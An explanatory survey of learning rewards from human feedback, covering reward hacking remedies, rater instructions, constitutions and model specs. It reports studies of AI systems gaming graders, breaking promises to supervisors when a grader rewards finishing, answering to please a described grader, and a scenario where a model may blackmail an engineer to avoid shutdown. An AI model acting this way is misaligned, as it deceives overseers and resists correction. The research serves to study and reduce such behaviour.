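Averaging several reward models helps when their errors differ. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents rarely went outside, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and single reward models sometimes accidentally assigned it a high reward. Some new agents trained on those models did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When trained on the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first agents. Averaging hardly changed how the first agents performed, so the usual evaluation would not have shown this benefit.

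An ensemble is less likely to remove an error that comes from the data, such as the reward for speed in the reaching task, because every member learns from the same correlation. For language models, Eisenstein and others conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Another approach is to estimate rewards pessimistically where data are thin. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 proof by Zhu and others for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Pessimism keeps the agent near behaviour that people have judged, so the agent misses any better behaviour further away.

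#### Penalties for moving away

The KL penalty in the standard language-model recipe has the same purpose, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this 2022 result may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is still useful if somebody knows when to stop, which Aouad and colleagues' rule is meant to determine.

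In their robot tasks, Tien and colleagues penalised the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour, using a discriminator to estimate how far it had strayed. The agents did even worse than without the penalty. The discriminator was another learned network in the reward, and the agents exploited it too.

These remedies all address errors in the reward. None would stop an agent from exploiting a reward that is correct for each step but wrong when summed over many steps, like the learned advantages that rewarded an agent for waiting forever.

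### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

An Atari agent finds a loophole by trial and error. A language model may also have learned what a grader is (the reward model or checking program that scores its work) and may choose its behaviour based on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour rather than a way of choosing behaviour. A model can hack a reward out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

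That makes reward-seeking hard to observe, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which a grader rewards one style of programming and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
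3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how much more often each style appeared when the grader was said to prefer it.

Setting the grader against another party matters because, if the documents described only the grader, a helpful model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users want it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

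They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law, the preferences changed comparatively little between versions.

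The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
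| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, and far less honest when it expected the opposite. In a separate test, a late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

These results come from versions of one model that had no safety training, mostly on programming tasks, where automatic checks are common. They do not show that a reward learned from human comparisons would have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some difference between the sets of documents influenced the models. They expect reward-seeking to increase as laboratories scale up reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches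 a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant even when it is rare at first. Højmark and colleagues recommend that developers check for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

Reward-seeking would also weaken the remedy that worked best in Atari, where a label against an exploit lowered the reward for that exploit and the agent stopped using it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model might learn from the same correction only that this grader penalises the behaviour, and continue it wherever it expects no grading.

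## What people still have to specify

A reward model is trained on people's answers, so someone has to decide what to ask, whom to ask, and what else the agent can find out about the task. These decisions can carry as much information as a hand-written reward.

### Instructions for the raters

The appendix to the 2017 preferences paper reprints the instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, with a separate rule for each robot. The one-legged robot should above all move to the right, and contractors were to use height to choose between two robots that did this about equally well. Some of the Atari rules also indicated how much an event mattered. In *BeamRider*, shooting an enemy ship was "good" and getting shot was "very bad". In *Breakout*, the guide to good play included hitting the ball, although the game awards points only for breaking blocks. These rules are shaped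 rewards written in English, as is the instruction to put the four-legged robot's posture first.

One rule even implied a particular reward formula. In the Reacher task, where a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a target, raters were told to prefer an arm that stays at an intermediate distance to one that is near for a while and far for a while. Suppose one arm stays 5 centimetres away, while another spends half the clip on the target and half 10 centimetres away. Their average distance is the same, so a reward of minus the distance would be the same for both. A reward of minus the squared distance averages −25 for the steady arm and −50 for the other, which agrees with the instruction.

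The instructions also told raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Atari raters were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In effect, this asked people to judge by partial return, as the reward model's formula assumes.

Even when a behaviour had no written reward function, people received written instructions describing it. For driving level with other cars in *Enduro*, the instructions warned against both passing and being passed, and said that an empty road was also fine.

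### What the environment gives away

In the standard versions of several robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent can learn to balance from that rule without any human feedback. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for every step, whatever the robot does. A robot that falls after 50 steps collects 50 points, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced the early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn like the rest of the reward. In the Atari games, they also withheld the signals that a life or a game was over. Instead, the program that answered comparisons applied a penalty in every game except *Pong*. They blacked out the scores, the speedometer in *Enduro*, and the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider*.

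These changes made the experiment a fairer test of learning from comparisons, but people still wrote the penalties by hand as part of the reward. Human raters also received instructions to treat a clip that shows the agent dying as "definitely bad" and a clip that begins after its death as average play. A developer who only wants a working robot has no reason to remove hints such as episode endings. If the robot then learns to stand, it does so partly because someone decided when an episode ends.

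### Raters, errors and inputs

Somebody also has to choose the raters and organise their work. One of the 2017 researchers labelled the clips for Reacher and the running robot because time was short. Contractors who did not know the algorithm labelled the other robot tasks. Progress on the one-legged robot was uneven because one contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule.

Designers cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes by behaviour alone, so they must assume something about how raters make mistakes. The 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random is one of many options. Simulations now often include several kinds of faulty rater, such as those who are short-sighted, sometimes press the wrong key or skip questions.

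The reward model's inputs limit what it can reward. The 2017 model for Atari received only the last four frames, so it could not reward an agent for entering a room for the first time unless those frames showed that the room was new. In PARED, the designers' eight features set a similar limit. Systems that learn from several sources also need a weight for each source.

### Written rewards beside learned ones

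Some recent robot systems add a learned reward to a hand-written one. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* does this for a simulated off-road robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and weights the learned reward by λ.

The written part rewards progress and reaching the goal, and penalises collisions, leaving the area, getting close to obstacles and jerky control. The learned part comes from 350 comparisons in which people also gave reasons from a fixed list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The network learns to predict both the choice and the reasons from features that the designers selected, such as the distance to the goal.

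The researchers compared four ways of training the learned part. One added a penalty for rewards that are large or change abruptly from step to step. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal, and how often three annotators chose its path without knowing which policy had produced it.

| Learned part trained with | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Chosen, λ = 0.1 | Chosen, λ = 0.2 |
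|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

In a separate test, the written reward alone led to success 67.5% of the time, so adding a reward learned only from comparisons seems not to have helped. Reasons helped, but so did the penalty, which required no extra information from people. The most successful version varied with λ, a number the designers chose. The tests covered only four scenes, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

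Experiments on a real robot arm give stronger evidence that a task reward is hard to do without. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. A classifier used camera images to give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A person could take over the controls at any time, and training treated the person's action as better than the one the policy had proposed. The arm learned from these corrections to press the bell from above instead of knocking it over from the side.

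The arm succeeded at the bell task every time, but only 34% of the time when Mo and colleagues removed the part of training that maximises the task reward. An earlier method that learns from corrections and ignores the task reward succeeded 0%, 6% and 4% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 100%, 70% and 68% for the full system. The corrections trained the policy directly, so the experiment did not test a reward model learned from comparisons. But as with Event2Reward, the system's designers still had to define success, here with a classifier instead of a formula.

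### Checkers and principles for language models

Explicit rewards have also returned in language model training. The programs that check answers in maths and programming are hand-written sparse rewards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that laboratories have begun to scale up this outcome-based reinforcement learning across increasingly diverse environments.

Reinforcement learning has sometimes made written advice unnecessary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, used to advise models to show their work before answering problems that involve calculation. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

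Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also trains on written principles, which it calls a constitution. As Anthropic describes the original method, the model first criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI system then compared answers and picked the less harmful one. Training used no human data on harmlessness, and the principles replaced the instructions given to human raters.

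Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 in more ways during training. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to produce documents about the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train later models.

Kutasov and colleagues tested some of these uses on older Claude models. They placed a model in fictional situations where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. This training reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate fell only to 19%.

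A reward learned from preferences was less useful here. In another experiment, the researchers collected examples of a model resisting similar temptations. Using a language model to select the good examples reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, and using the preference model from Claude's ordinary training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at evaluating this kind of situation. At the time, nearly all the data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chats, where the model does not act on its own.

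However, written principles do not replace the other rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards elsewhere in training, and that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

OpenAI publishes less about how it uses its Model Spec in training. It calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the intended behaviour but not the training method. OpenAI trains models to follow the spec and tests them against it, using different techniques for different kinds of behaviour.

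Parts of the Spec resemble labelled comparisons. Many principles come with a prompt, an answer that follows the principle and one that violates it. For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the good answer provides it, while the bad answer insists on discussing the ethics first. A reward model would have to infer the principle from many such pairs, whereas the Spec states the principle and uses the pair to illustrate it.

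### When raters disagree

Most methods pool everyone's answers into one reward model. Suppose 60% of raters always want a robot to walk fast and 40% always want it to walk slowly. A fast clip then wins 60% of its comparisons with a slow one, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher. The data would look the same if every rater slightly preferred fast walking and chose it 60% of the time. In both cases, the robot gets the most reward by always walking fast. That suits raters who all slightly prefer fast walking, but when raters are split, 40% of them get what they dislike every time.

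Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, look for a middle course between one reward for everybody and one for each person. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups:

1. A network learns from unlabelled recordings to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This gives it a useful description of movement before it receives any ratings.
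2. A program assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's ratings of clips as good or bad. It then retrains each reward model, mainly on the ratings of its own users, and repeats the process.
3. Reinforcement learning trains one policy for each group.

The tests of PREC used four simulated walking and running robots and 30 users, who each rated 50 or 100 clips. When the ratings contained no errors, using three or five groups gave better results on every robot than a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user. This held for both the average user and the least satisfied 30%. A single user's ratings were too few to train a reliable reward model.

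Some users still fared badly. On the four-legged robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. All the users were simulated, and their preferences differed only in how they weighted three qualities, including stability and steady direction. Real people may also disagree about which qualities matter.

Whoever deploys robots with PREC also has to set the number of groups. More groups can represent more tastes, but every extra policy needs its own safety checks. Kim and colleagues give the example of medical exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation and clinical evaluation. Somebody also has to decide whether average satisfaction matters more than the satisfaction of the worst-off, since the ratings can't settle that question.

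OpenAI's Model Spec sets an order of authority for resolving conflicting wishes. Some safety rules bind everyone, but users and developers can override many of the defaults. For example, the model should normally comply when a user asks to be insulted in fun, despite a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help a user make a bomb. OpenAI argues that making models more intelligent would not remove the need for such choices, because people disagree about values.

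### Easier to write, harder to check

Supporters of these methods can argue that people now specify tasks in a form they handle better. More than half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' experiment wrote a faulty reward formula for a tiny grid. For the four-legged robot, a sentence about posture worked better than the programmed bonus. Ordinary language also lets more people take part. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and public criticism has led to many revisions. OpenAI reports that disagreements often became easier to resolve once people wrote down the trade-offs precisely.

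The objection is that the agent does not maximise the text itself. Raters or an AI judge have to interpret it, a reward model has to generalise from their answers, and the policy may still learn something different. Knox, Allievi and colleagues found flaws in published reward functions for driving with a few sanity checks because they could read the formulas. A reward model's weights cannot be checked this way. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

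Developers who write down principles for a model also have to choose between precise rules and general reasons. Anthropic says rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It now mostly explains its reasons and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, so that models can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the update drops most of the style rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one, but objects that many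 of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Readers cannot predict from the text what a model will do in those cases, so they have to test it. OpenAI publishes test scenarios for this purpose, covering as many of the Spec's statements as it could, with a few examples for each.
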